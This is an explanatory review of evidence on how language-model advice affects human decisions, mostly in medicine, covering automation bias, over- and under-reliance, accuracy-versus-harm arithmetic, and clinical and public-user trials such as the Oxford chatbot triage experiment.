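# Language-model decision support when human feedback is scarce: effects on decisions in everyday and safety-critical work

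## What does minimal human feedback mean, and how is a better decision measured?

Language-model decision support is advice or analysis that a large language model gives to a person who makes the final decision and is responsible for it. A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text, and anyone can question one in ordinary language through a chatbot such as ChatGPT. *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024) sorts this help by the phases of a decision that Herbert Simon described. The model can help a person identify the problem and collect facts, draw up options, and compare them before choosing.

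A traveller planning a week by train might tell a language model where she wants to go, then book one of the routes it proposes, which has a fifty-minute connection. If the connection turns out too tight, she loses an afternoon. People often use chatbots for everyday advice like this. UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that "practical guidance", meaning personalised advice and ideas, made up around 29% of ChatGPT use in 2025.

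Suppose a nurse in a small clinic with no doctor on site asks the model whether a man with a fever and a headache can go home with painkillers. Like the traveller, she types a question, gets a fluent answer and makes the decision herself. But her work is safety-critical, meaning that a wrong decision can cause death, injury or serious damage.

### Three places where feedback can be scarce

Feedback is minimal when at least one of three kinds is scarce. User input is whatever the person tells the model during the consultation, including facts, answers to its questions, and corrections. Outcome feedback is what the person later learns about whether the advice or the decision was right. Training feedback is the human ratings or labels that developers use to adapt a model to a task. Any one of these can be missing while the other two are plentiful, as the nurse's case shows.

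Suppose first that user input is scarce because she is busy and types a single line, "fever and headache, can he go home?" She leaves out that the man also has a stiff neck, a warning sign of meningitis. The developers may have tuned the model on thousands of clinicians' ratings, and the district hospital may ring her the next morning with the diagnosis. Neither helps the model answer well when she asks, because her question didn't mention the stiff neck.

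On another day she types out the full history and answers every follow-up question. She follows the advice to send the man home and never sees him again. He may have recovered or gone to a hospital in the next town. She gets no outcome feedback, so this consultation gives her no reason to trust the model more or less next time.

Or the nurse gives the full history and the hospital does report back, but no clinician has ever rated the model's answers to questions from clinics like hers. The model might recommend scans that the nearest hospital cannot do. The nurse can learn to work around this, but the model will keep recommending them because nobody has turned her experience into training feedback.

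*MAM-AI* (2026) describes a real system that lacked almost every kind of human feedback. It is a language-model aid for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a tablet and looks up medical documents before it answers. Its developers had no data from real clinical use. Other language models had scored the answers for quality and safety, and clinicians had yet to review the ones flagged as dangerous. The developers had also tested the aid only in English, though the clinics work in Swahili, and a nurse who has to describe a patient in a second language may well give less detail.

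Published work calls all of these things "feedback", and often "human feedback". *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "human feedback" for ratings, direct edits, instructions, demonstrations and even preferences inferred from a user's clicks, whether they arrive before, during or after a task. Under this usage, a nurse's correction during a consultation and a paid rater's preference between two stored answers both count as human feedback. Eigner and Händler, by contrast, describe AI-assisted decisions as a repeating cycle in which a situation arises, the AI suggests an action that may be wrong, the person decides, and the environment returns feedback from which the person learns when to trust the suggestions. The model may receive none of this feedback.

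Because "feedback" can mean several things, a finding about one kind is easily misapplied to another. Suppose an experiment showed that ratings from a few dozen clinicians were enough to tune a model for questions about fever. That would be encouraging about training feedback, but it would not show whether the tuned model can handle a one-line question, or whether a nurse who never learns what happened to her patients can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Older research on decision aids cannot simply fill these gaps. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers on decisions supported by language models and point out that human-written input was studied less in earlier algorithmic aids. Much of the older work examined aids that read gauges or a fixed set of data fields, so the question of how much users chose to tell the aid rarely came up.

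### Automation bias and the vocabulary of reliance

Much of the vocabulary for the problems people have when taking advice from machines comes from aviation. By the 1990s, flight computers calculated fuel-efficient routes and diagnosed faults as well as flying the aircraft. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) used "automation bias" for the errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of searching vigilantly for information themselves. They reported evidence of it from pilots' own accounts, pilots in flight simulators and students doing non-flight tasks. The term now usually means the tendency behind these errors, to accept automated output and discount evidence against it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use it this way in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University policy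 brief.

The aviation researchers divided the resulting errors into two kinds. An error of commission is following wrong advice. The nurse commits one if she accepts the model's wrong answer that the man has flu and sends him home despite his stiff neck. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The nurse commits one if she asks only about the dose of a painkiller, reads an answer that mentions no danger signs, and doesn't check for them herself.

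Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that separated the two. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

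The aid improved performance on average but made it much worse where the aid failed. Participants who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 events, against 83.68 for those without it. But aided participants missed 2.44 of the six events for which it gave no alert, while unaided participants missed 0.18, and they followed 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. The participants were students using a simple alerting device, so the pattern is more useful than the exact rates, which are a poor guide to how nurses would do with chatbots. Separate experiments measure how often people follow a language model's wrong advice. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that a related failing, complacency, affects experts as well as novices when several tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not cure it.

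Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. The distinction goes back at least to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation and traced much disuse to false alarms. Both terms describe behaviour, which *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes from trust, an attitude. For example, a nurse who distrusts the model may still follow its advice because twenty patients are waiting.

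The sensible aim is calibrated reliance, which means following advice more often where it is more likely to be right. The nurse might accept the model's answers on common drug doses, if they have proved dependable, and check its answers on rare infections against a manual. This is less demanding than the "appropriate reliance" of much recent literature, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes as telling correct from incorrect advice in each case and acting on the difference. The nurse can be well calibrated without knowing whether any particular answer is right. Following all the advice would not count as calibrated reliance, because it involves no judgement about the advice, even though it scores well when the model is very accurate.

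To observe reliance directly, experimenters usually ask for a first answer, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. The informative cases are those in which the first answer and the advice disagree and one of them is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible results, here with plainer names:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
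| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch (over-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Sound answer kept |

Outside the laboratory, people seldom write down a first answer before asking for advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore also estimates acceptance by comparing advised people with a control group that judged the same cases without advice. If 40% of the control group disagree with the model's recommendation on a case, but only 10% of the advised group do, advice has removed 30 of the 40 percentage points of disagreement, an acceptance rate of 75%. Averaging these rates separately over cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong gives one rate for useful acceptance and another for harmful acceptance.

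All of these measures are harder to apply to a conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that a chat has no single moment at which the advice arrives. The user may accept one paragraph of an answer and reject the next, and an early reply may shape the user's later questions. A count of switches captures little of that. Researchers can still compare how often people end up right with and without the model, provided there is a right answer, and this is perhaps why they use that measure so often. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 measured final accuracy, 13 measured over-reliance and eight measured under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 used novices.

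### Joint accuracy and its blind spot

Let p be the model's accuracy, the share of cases in which its advice is right. Let a be the chance that the person ends up right when the model is right, and b the chance that the person ends up right when the model is wrong. The accuracy of the two together is then

joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and a person without advice is right in 75%. With the model's advice, the person is right in 95% of the cases where the model is right and in 30% of those where it is wrong. The person's overall accuracy with advice is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.885, so the advice improves their decisions from 75% correct to 88.5%.

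If the person's first answer is right in 75% of cases, whether the model's advice is right or wrong, then a = 0.95 means that people correct four in five of their wrong first answers when the advice is right, and b = 0.3 means that they keep only two in five of their right first answers when the advice is wrong. This assumes that nobody abandons a right answer that the model confirms, and that nobody who starts wrong and receives wrong advice ends up right. The person and model together are also slightly less accurate than the model alone, which is right in 90% of cases. They therefore don't achieve what Eigner and Händler call "complementarity", the hoped-for result in which person and machine together do better than either alone.

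A single accuracy figure does not show how the person reached it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that the same gain can come from adopting correct advice more often or from discriminating better between correct and incorrect advice. A second, more sceptical person might have a = 0.90 and b = 0.75. Wrong advice does not lower this person's accuracy, yet joint accuracy is 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.75, again 0.885.

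The difference shows when errors are weighted by the harm they do. Suppose an error does 1 unit of harm where the model is right and 10 where the model is wrong. Such a gap is plausible, though not guaranteed, if the model fails mainly on unusual presentations and those are also the dangerous ones. The factor of ten is only for illustration. The unaided person errs in a quarter of all cases, so expected harm is 0.9 × 0.25 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.475 per case. For the first advised person, it is 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.70 × 10 = 0.745.

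| | Accuracy | Expected harm per case |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 75% | 0.475 |
| Advised, a = 0.95 and b = 0.30 | 88.5% | 0.745 |
| Advised, a = 0.90 and b = 0.75 | 88.5% | 0.340 |

The first person makes fewer than half as many mistakes as before but does over 50% more harm. The increase comes from the one case in ten where the model is wrong, in which the person's own success rate has fallen from 75% to 30%. For this person, advice increases total harm once errors in those cases are more than four times as harmful as errors in the others. The traveller is probably well below that ratio, since missing a train does about the same harm whoever was wrong, so average accuracy is a fair guide for her. The nurse can't assume that errors are about equally harmful in both kinds of case.

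All of this assumes that an unaided person is right 75% of the time, both in cases the model gets right and in cases it gets wrong. But the cases the model gets wrong may also be harder for people, and wrong advice would then turn fewer correct decisions into wrong ones. If the unaided person is still right in 75% of cases overall, but in fewer than 45% of those the model gets wrong, advice lowers expected harm even with the tenfold weighting.

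The assumption can also fail in the other direction, as it did in Skitka's experiment. Without the aid, participants responded correctly to about 82% of the 88 events on which it would have been right, and to nearly 99% of the 12 on which it would have been wrong. The second figure is partly an artefact, because participants without the aid had no false instructions to follow. With the aid, they responded correctly to about 94% of the 88 events and 47% of the 12. Total accuracy rose by five points, but the benefit would disappear if an error on those 12 events were only about 1.8 times as serious as an error on the others.

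## Do people decide better with a language model than without one?

Doctors working through written cases usually score higher with a language model than without one, though the gain has ranged from almost nothing to 28 percentage points. In working clinics, language models have improved the notes and care plans that health workers write, but researchers have not yet shown that patients do better as a result. Almost all the evidence on this question comes from medicine. When researchers also tested the stronger models alone on the same cases, the models scored at least as well as the people who had access to them.

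### Trials on written cases

*ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 50 US physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions. They then saw advice from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and could change their answers. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who had watched a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who had watched a Black woman. But the experiment used only one case, and no group reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering alone.

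In a Stanford-led trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) dealt with that problem by randomly assigning 50 US physicians to separate groups, one with GPT-4 and one without. Both groups could use their normal reference works and search engines. For each case, the physicians named three plausible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the likeliest and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

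The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without. The estimated difference of two points had a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so on cases like these a modest benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. The odds of getting the final diagnosis at least partly right were 1.9 times as high with the model, but the confidence interval, from 0.9 to 4.0, included 1, which would mean no effect. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

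*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) describes a trial of "management reasoning", which means choosing tests and treatments and weighing their risks once there is a likely diagnosis. Ninety-two physicians worked through cases that revealed new information in stages. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, against 35.7% for those without, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. These low scores don't mean poor care, because the marking scheme gave points for every answer that an expert panel thought reasonable and had no pass mark, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024).

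The scoring scheme also deducted no points for wrong answers, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length cut the advantage to 3.7 points. Potential harm, which was rated separately, differed little. Graders saw a high likelihood of harm in 4.2% of answers with the model and 2.9% without, and a medium likelihood in 8.5% and 11.4%. GPT-4 therefore helped physicians think of more of the right things to do, but their plans were not clearly safer.

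A trial in Pakistan produced a much larger gain. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 licensed physicians who diagnosed written cases between December 2024 and May 2025. Physicians with access to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 71.4% on average, while those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

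All the physicians had taken a course on language models. The trial's registration, Akhtar (2025), *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support*, required at least ten hours of training in using the model, writing prompts and evaluating its output. According to LUMS, the university in Pakistan whose researchers led the trial, the course lasted 20 hours and taught physicians to recognise when the model gets things wrong. The trial can't show whether this training explains the difference from the American result, because both groups took the course. It measured the effect of access to the model among trained physicians, and measuring the effect of training would require another group with access but no course. The Pakistani physicians also had more room to improve, since those without the model scored 43% on their cases, while the Americans without it scored 74% on theirs.

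Two smaller studies fit the idea that a model helps people most in areas they know least about, or when its advice comes in a form they can use. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, 28 physicians diagnosed five cases of rare blood disease before and after seeing a model's suggestions. Scores rose, and the differences between junior doctors and blood specialists disappeared, but this study also had no comparison group. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) found gains in radiology of 5.0 points from a model's standard answer and 2.5 points from its list of possible diagnoses, neither clearly different from zero. It concluded that the format of the advice has a large effect.

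### Trials in working clinics

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's decision aid, AI Consult, sends what the officer types into the patient's record to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers used the first version in only about 60% of visits, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), so Penda rebuilt it to run in the background.

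One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a sign of a possible heart defect. She credited AI Consult, which double-checks her work, and said she would have missed the sign on any other day. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. An aid that prompts a person to look again can prevent an error of omission if the record contains enough information to trigger the prompt.

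OpenAI, which partnered with Penda on the research, reported in 2025 that clinical officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, over 39,849 visits. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that then tested whether patients benefited. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more advanced care, a missed diagnosis and death.

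Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the aid and 2.0% of patients whose officer didn't. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the aid, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the clinics contributed very unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. Neither figure shows a clear effect. The researchers estimate the true effect at between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

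The notes did improve. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that a note recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the aid. But officers could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a better note does not always mean the patient received different care. The researchers found no improvement in the specific kinds of care they checked, including antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs, and care for high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

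Officers also left much of the advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the aid had shown a red alert and judged its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 72%. Some under-reliance may be unavoidable in an 11-minute visit, but it limits how much good advice can achieve.

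In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics in Nigeria draft a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments on it, and then revise the plan if they wished. A fully trained doctor also saw each patient and assessed the plans blind, a check that the Kenyan trial lacked. The researchers could therefore compare the draft and final plans against the judgement of someone who had examined the patient. Abaluck (2025), in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, had registered this design beforehand.

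The health workers liked the model's advice and changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who reviewed some of the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans. But Abaluck and colleagues report that the doctors on site saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. The advice spared some patients malaria tests that would have come back negative, but it led to more negative tests for urinary infections and anaemia. It did not significantly increase the number of cases of these two conditions that the tests detected.

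The disagreement between the two sets of doctors is a reason to be cautious about any evaluation based on written cases. A reviewer who has only the note sees roughly what the model saw, and will tend to approve a plan that fits the note well. The doctor on site may know that the note is incomplete or wrong. Higher ratings from reviews of written notes, in Kenya as well as in Nigeria, are therefore weak evidence that patients received better care.

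### Counting helpful and harmful switches

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked people to answer a question, read a model's analysis and answer again. This let them count both the wrong answers people corrected after advice and the right answers they abandoned. The 162 participants worked online and said they had medical training or clinical experience. The questions came from the US medical licensing examination.

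Over all eight models, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. A selection of the models shows how much the results varied:

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Helpful switches | Harmful switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT version) | 50.0% | 15.1% | 6.6% |

Each model's switch rates are shares of all the answers people gave after reading its analysis. GPT-5.1 produced more than ten helpful switches for every harmful one, so its advice would do net damage only if a harmful switch did over ten times as much harm as a helpful switch did good. For the small Tülu model, that threshold is a little over two times. But with 939 answers spread over eight models, a rate of 2.4% probably represents only two or three answers, so the difference between 2.4% and zero means little.

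People did not always adopt the model's answer. Among those who had started with the right answer, 10.3% abandoned it when the model was wrong, and 5.6% did so even when the model was right. One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax and good hearing had no other problem, then changed the answer, apparently because of a single phrase in the analysis about possible undiagnosed hearing loss. In 32 cases, people switched to the right answer after reading an analysis that reached a wrong one. Trials that deliberately put errors in the advice better measure how often people follow it when it is wrong.

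### What the participants had to work with

The studies differed in how much information the model had about each case, how long people had to check its advice, and whether people found out if their decisions were right.

| Study | User input | Time | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Physicians' own questions about a full written case | One hour for up to six cases | None reported |
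| Goh and colleagues, management | Physicians' own questions about a written case that unfolded in stages | One hour for up to five cases | None reported |
| Pakistani trial | Physicians' own questions about a written case | 75 minutes for up to six cases | None reported |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | The officer's record of the visit, sent automatically | Median visit of 11 minutes | Penda's usual audits, peer review and performance feedback |
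| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | The health worker's notes and draft plan | No limit reported | None reported |
| Cheng and colleagues | None, because the analysis was ready beforehand | No limit reported | Correct answers after revision |

Physicians working on written cases got little feedback on outcomes but had plenty of information, because a clinician had already examined the patient and written down findings that they could pass on to the model. The Kenyan officers had to gather the facts themselves, but they worked for an organisation that audits its care more than most, which Agweyu and colleagues think may have left less room for improvement. None of these studies gave some participants more feedback than others, so none can show how much scarce feedback harms decisions.

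### Why a person with a model can do worse than the model alone

In the previous section's notation, the person and model together do better than the model alone only if

(1 − p)·b > p·(1 − a).

The left side is the share of cases in which the person corrects the model's error. The right side is the share in which the person goes wrong despite good advice. Suppose the model is right in 90% of cases and the person catches half of its errors. That gains five percentage points, but the gain disappears if the person goes wrong in about 5.6% of the cases where the model was right. If the model is right in 98% of cases and the person still catches half of its errors, the limit falls to about 1%. People can beat their own unaided score much more easily, because any error they correct on the model's advice counts towards it.

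People in these studies fell far short of such limits. When Cheng and colleagues' participants started with a wrong answer and the model had the right one, they switched to it only 36.4% of the time. A net gain of 23.2 points would have brought them to GPT-5.1's own accuracy of 86.7% only if they had started at 63.5%, and the average starting accuracy in the study was 45.7%.

A person who can't tell which advice is good has sensible reasons to keep a first answer, but other explanations are possible. In the American diagnosis trial, the researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case with a carefully prepared prompt, whereas the physicians wrote their own questions and may have left things out. *From Tool to Teammate*, a later randomised trial, started from the problem of poor prompting and tested a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. The Pakistani physicians had studied prompting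 but still scored 11.5 points below the model. Marking schemes that reward long lists of findings may also favour a program that writes them quickly over a doctor with ten minutes per case.

In the management trial, physicians who used GPT-4 scored about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the advantage the model had in the diagnosis trial disappeared. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* suggests that this difference could come from the task, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians used the model. The two trials differed in all of these, so we can't tell from their results which one mattered.

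The same pattern appears with other kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, few of which used language models. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The losses occurred in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to underperform it when that was the AI. Cheng and colleagues' small Tülu model may be an example of such a gain. If its readers started at the study's average, they finished at about 54%, above the model's own 50%.

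*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a more recent review, finds the firmest benefits in narrow detection tasks. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. That system reads images and is not a language model, and a radiologist can check its suggestion by looking at the image again. Sánchez finds no such benefit in open-ended diagnosis, but counts the American trial as the only randomised one and so leaves out the Pakistani result.

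### Should the model make the decision?

If people mostly make a good model less accurate, there is a case for letting it decide, and newer models strengthen that case. In a 2026 *Science* study by Peter Brodeur, Adam Rodman and colleagues, a newer model scored a median of 89% on management cases, against 41% for physicians with GPT-4 and 34% for physicians with conventional resources, according to epocrates. No physician in that comparison had the newer model's help. The two physician figures match the medians from the management trial, so they appear to come from answers that physicians gave in 2023 and 2024.

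The same study used 76 real emergency cases. At triage, when staff knew least about the patient, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for physicians. Rodman told JMIR that the result shows the models' diagnostic skill is not an artefact of written test cases, though it does not show that deploying them improves care. He compared their role to a second set of eyes. Brodeur told DHInsights, in *AI vs. physicians* (2026), that the researchers were "in no way" advocating replacing physicians with AI.

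A common reply is that test cases come with complete information and a known answer. In the American diagnosis trial, clinicians had chosen the cases, summarised the findings and left out very rare diseases, and someone had already interviewed and examined the patients. Goh and colleagues cited this human preparation as a reason not to treat the model's 92% score as support for autonomous use. In the previous section's example, a model deciding alone can take the patient's stiff neck into account only if somebody thinks to examine it or the model's output prompts them to. The gap between the model's score and its users' is wide when members of the public have to supply the facts themselves, as in an Oxford experiment on symptoms.

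Tests that reveal a case in steps partly support this reply. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* reports that every model in one study failed on more than 80% of differential diagnoses, the early lists of what might be wrong, but on fewer than 40% of final diagnoses. One of the study's researchers told Medical Economics that tests of final answers overstate how ready the models are, because a doctor needs the early list to decide what information to collect.

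These failure rates are compatible with the emergency study, where the model's lead over doctors was greatest when information was scarcest. The failure rates measure the model against a correct answer, whereas the emergency study compared it with doctors. A model can miss most early diagnoses and still miss fewer than a doctor given the same few facts. Incomplete information is therefore a weaker objection to letting the model decide when someone has already written the facts down than when someone still has to find them.

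Higher accuracy in a fair comparison may not mean less harm. The previous section gave errors ten times the weight in cases the model gets wrong. With that weighting, a model that decides alone and is right in 90% of cases would cause 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 unit of harm per case, compared with 0.475 for the unaided person and 0.340 for the sceptical person with advice. If all errors are weighted equally, the model causes the least harm. None of these trials measured the real weights.

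The traveller choosing a train can go by average accuracy, so she may do well to take the route the model recommends if she has told it everything that matters to her. But none of these trials tested a decision like hers, so the only support for doing this comes from the arithmetic and from results with doctors.

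## What happens when the user tells the model little?

In an Oxford-led experiment, people who described a medical problem to a chatbot in their own words did much worse than the same chatbot did when given a full written account, partly because their descriptions left out facts. They chose the right level of care no more often than people who used a search engine or another familiar source, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong. Models that interview the user first give better diagnoses, but studies of them have not measured whether users then make better decisions.

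### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two written scenarios each about someone falling ill in everyday life, drawn from a set of ten that ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

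The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The fourth group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario directly and asked them the same two questions.

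| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | At most about 48% | No significant difference from people using the models |

The 48% is calculated from the reported odds. People using their usual sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13) as people using a chatbot. They were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions on the doctors' "red flag" list. People in every group tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

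The chatbots made no measurable difference to the level of care participants chose, which is the actual decision here. They could not have made a very large difference, because the models alone were right only 56% of the time. The participants were also acting out a case, so nobody was frightened or in pain. But they had every relevant symptom written in front of them, whereas a sick person first has to notice the symptoms.

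### Where the right answer got lost

While talking to users, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of about 69%. The models scored 94.9% alone, and their users' final answers scored under 34.5%. Roughly 26 percentage points were therefore lost before the model made a useful suggestion, and at least another 34 between that suggestion and the user's final answer.

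Much of the loss described earlier came from facts that users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Users mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16, sometimes because the model asked. One person whose scenario described gallstones did not tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else.

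Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the model correctly advised going to an emergency room. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told The New York Times, in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). A doctor would normally ask how the headache started, because patients often don't know which details matter.

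The models also misread facts they did have. In two conversations, they expanded on a single term that was not central to the case. In one of these, the term was "Saudi Arabia". In a third conversation, the model recommended calling a partial US phone number and then Australia's emergency number, although the participants lived in the UK.

The later loss happened even though the model had already suggested the right answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so users were barely better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

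A family doctor who co-wrote the study said in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis. Others may have considered and rejected it, which would be under-reliance. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody gave an answer before the conversation. Two users appear to have trusted the model because it seemed human, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". Another user held back some symptoms and later used them to check the model's suggestions.

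### Why exam questions and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical models on questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues picked 236 such questions about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the scores of the people who had used it. The model's exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored under 20% on the matching scenario. An exam question gives all the facts needed and a short list of possible answers, so it tests neither of the steps at which the Oxford participants failed to reach the right answer.

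The researchers also tested simulated patients, which seem closer to real use. They had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use simple language and consult one of the three chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, so they too did better than people. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted real people's choice of care and did not predict which scenarios people would find hard to diagnose.

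The likely reason is that a language model playing a patient still reads and writes like a language model. It has the whole scenario in its prompt and passes on the details in an orderly way, and it is unlikely to skim a long reply or forget one of several suggestions. Simulations may still help developers find faults cheaply, but a good score in a simulation is weak evidence of how people will do.

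### What tests with newer models found

One objection to the study by Bean and colleagues is that they collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. The doctor writing in Business Standard responded that newer versions seem to have the same problems with triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care). The evidence for this is mixed, and results depend heavily on how researchers run the test.

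*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health chatbot on 60 written cases. In its best-known result, the chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that this figure comes from 33 of 64 answers about just four cases. The test also required the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D and did not let it ask questions.

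Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 60 cases through six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergencies, the models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers to the original prompt. When the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models reply freely, the figure rose to 50%. But all the free replies that recommended too little urgency still told the patient to get care the same day, and 60% of the free replies asked the patient to check or report something and made more urgent action depend on the result. What would have happened next can't be known from a single-message test, because it depends largely on whether the patient replied, and in the Oxford transcripts many users never supplied the missing facts.

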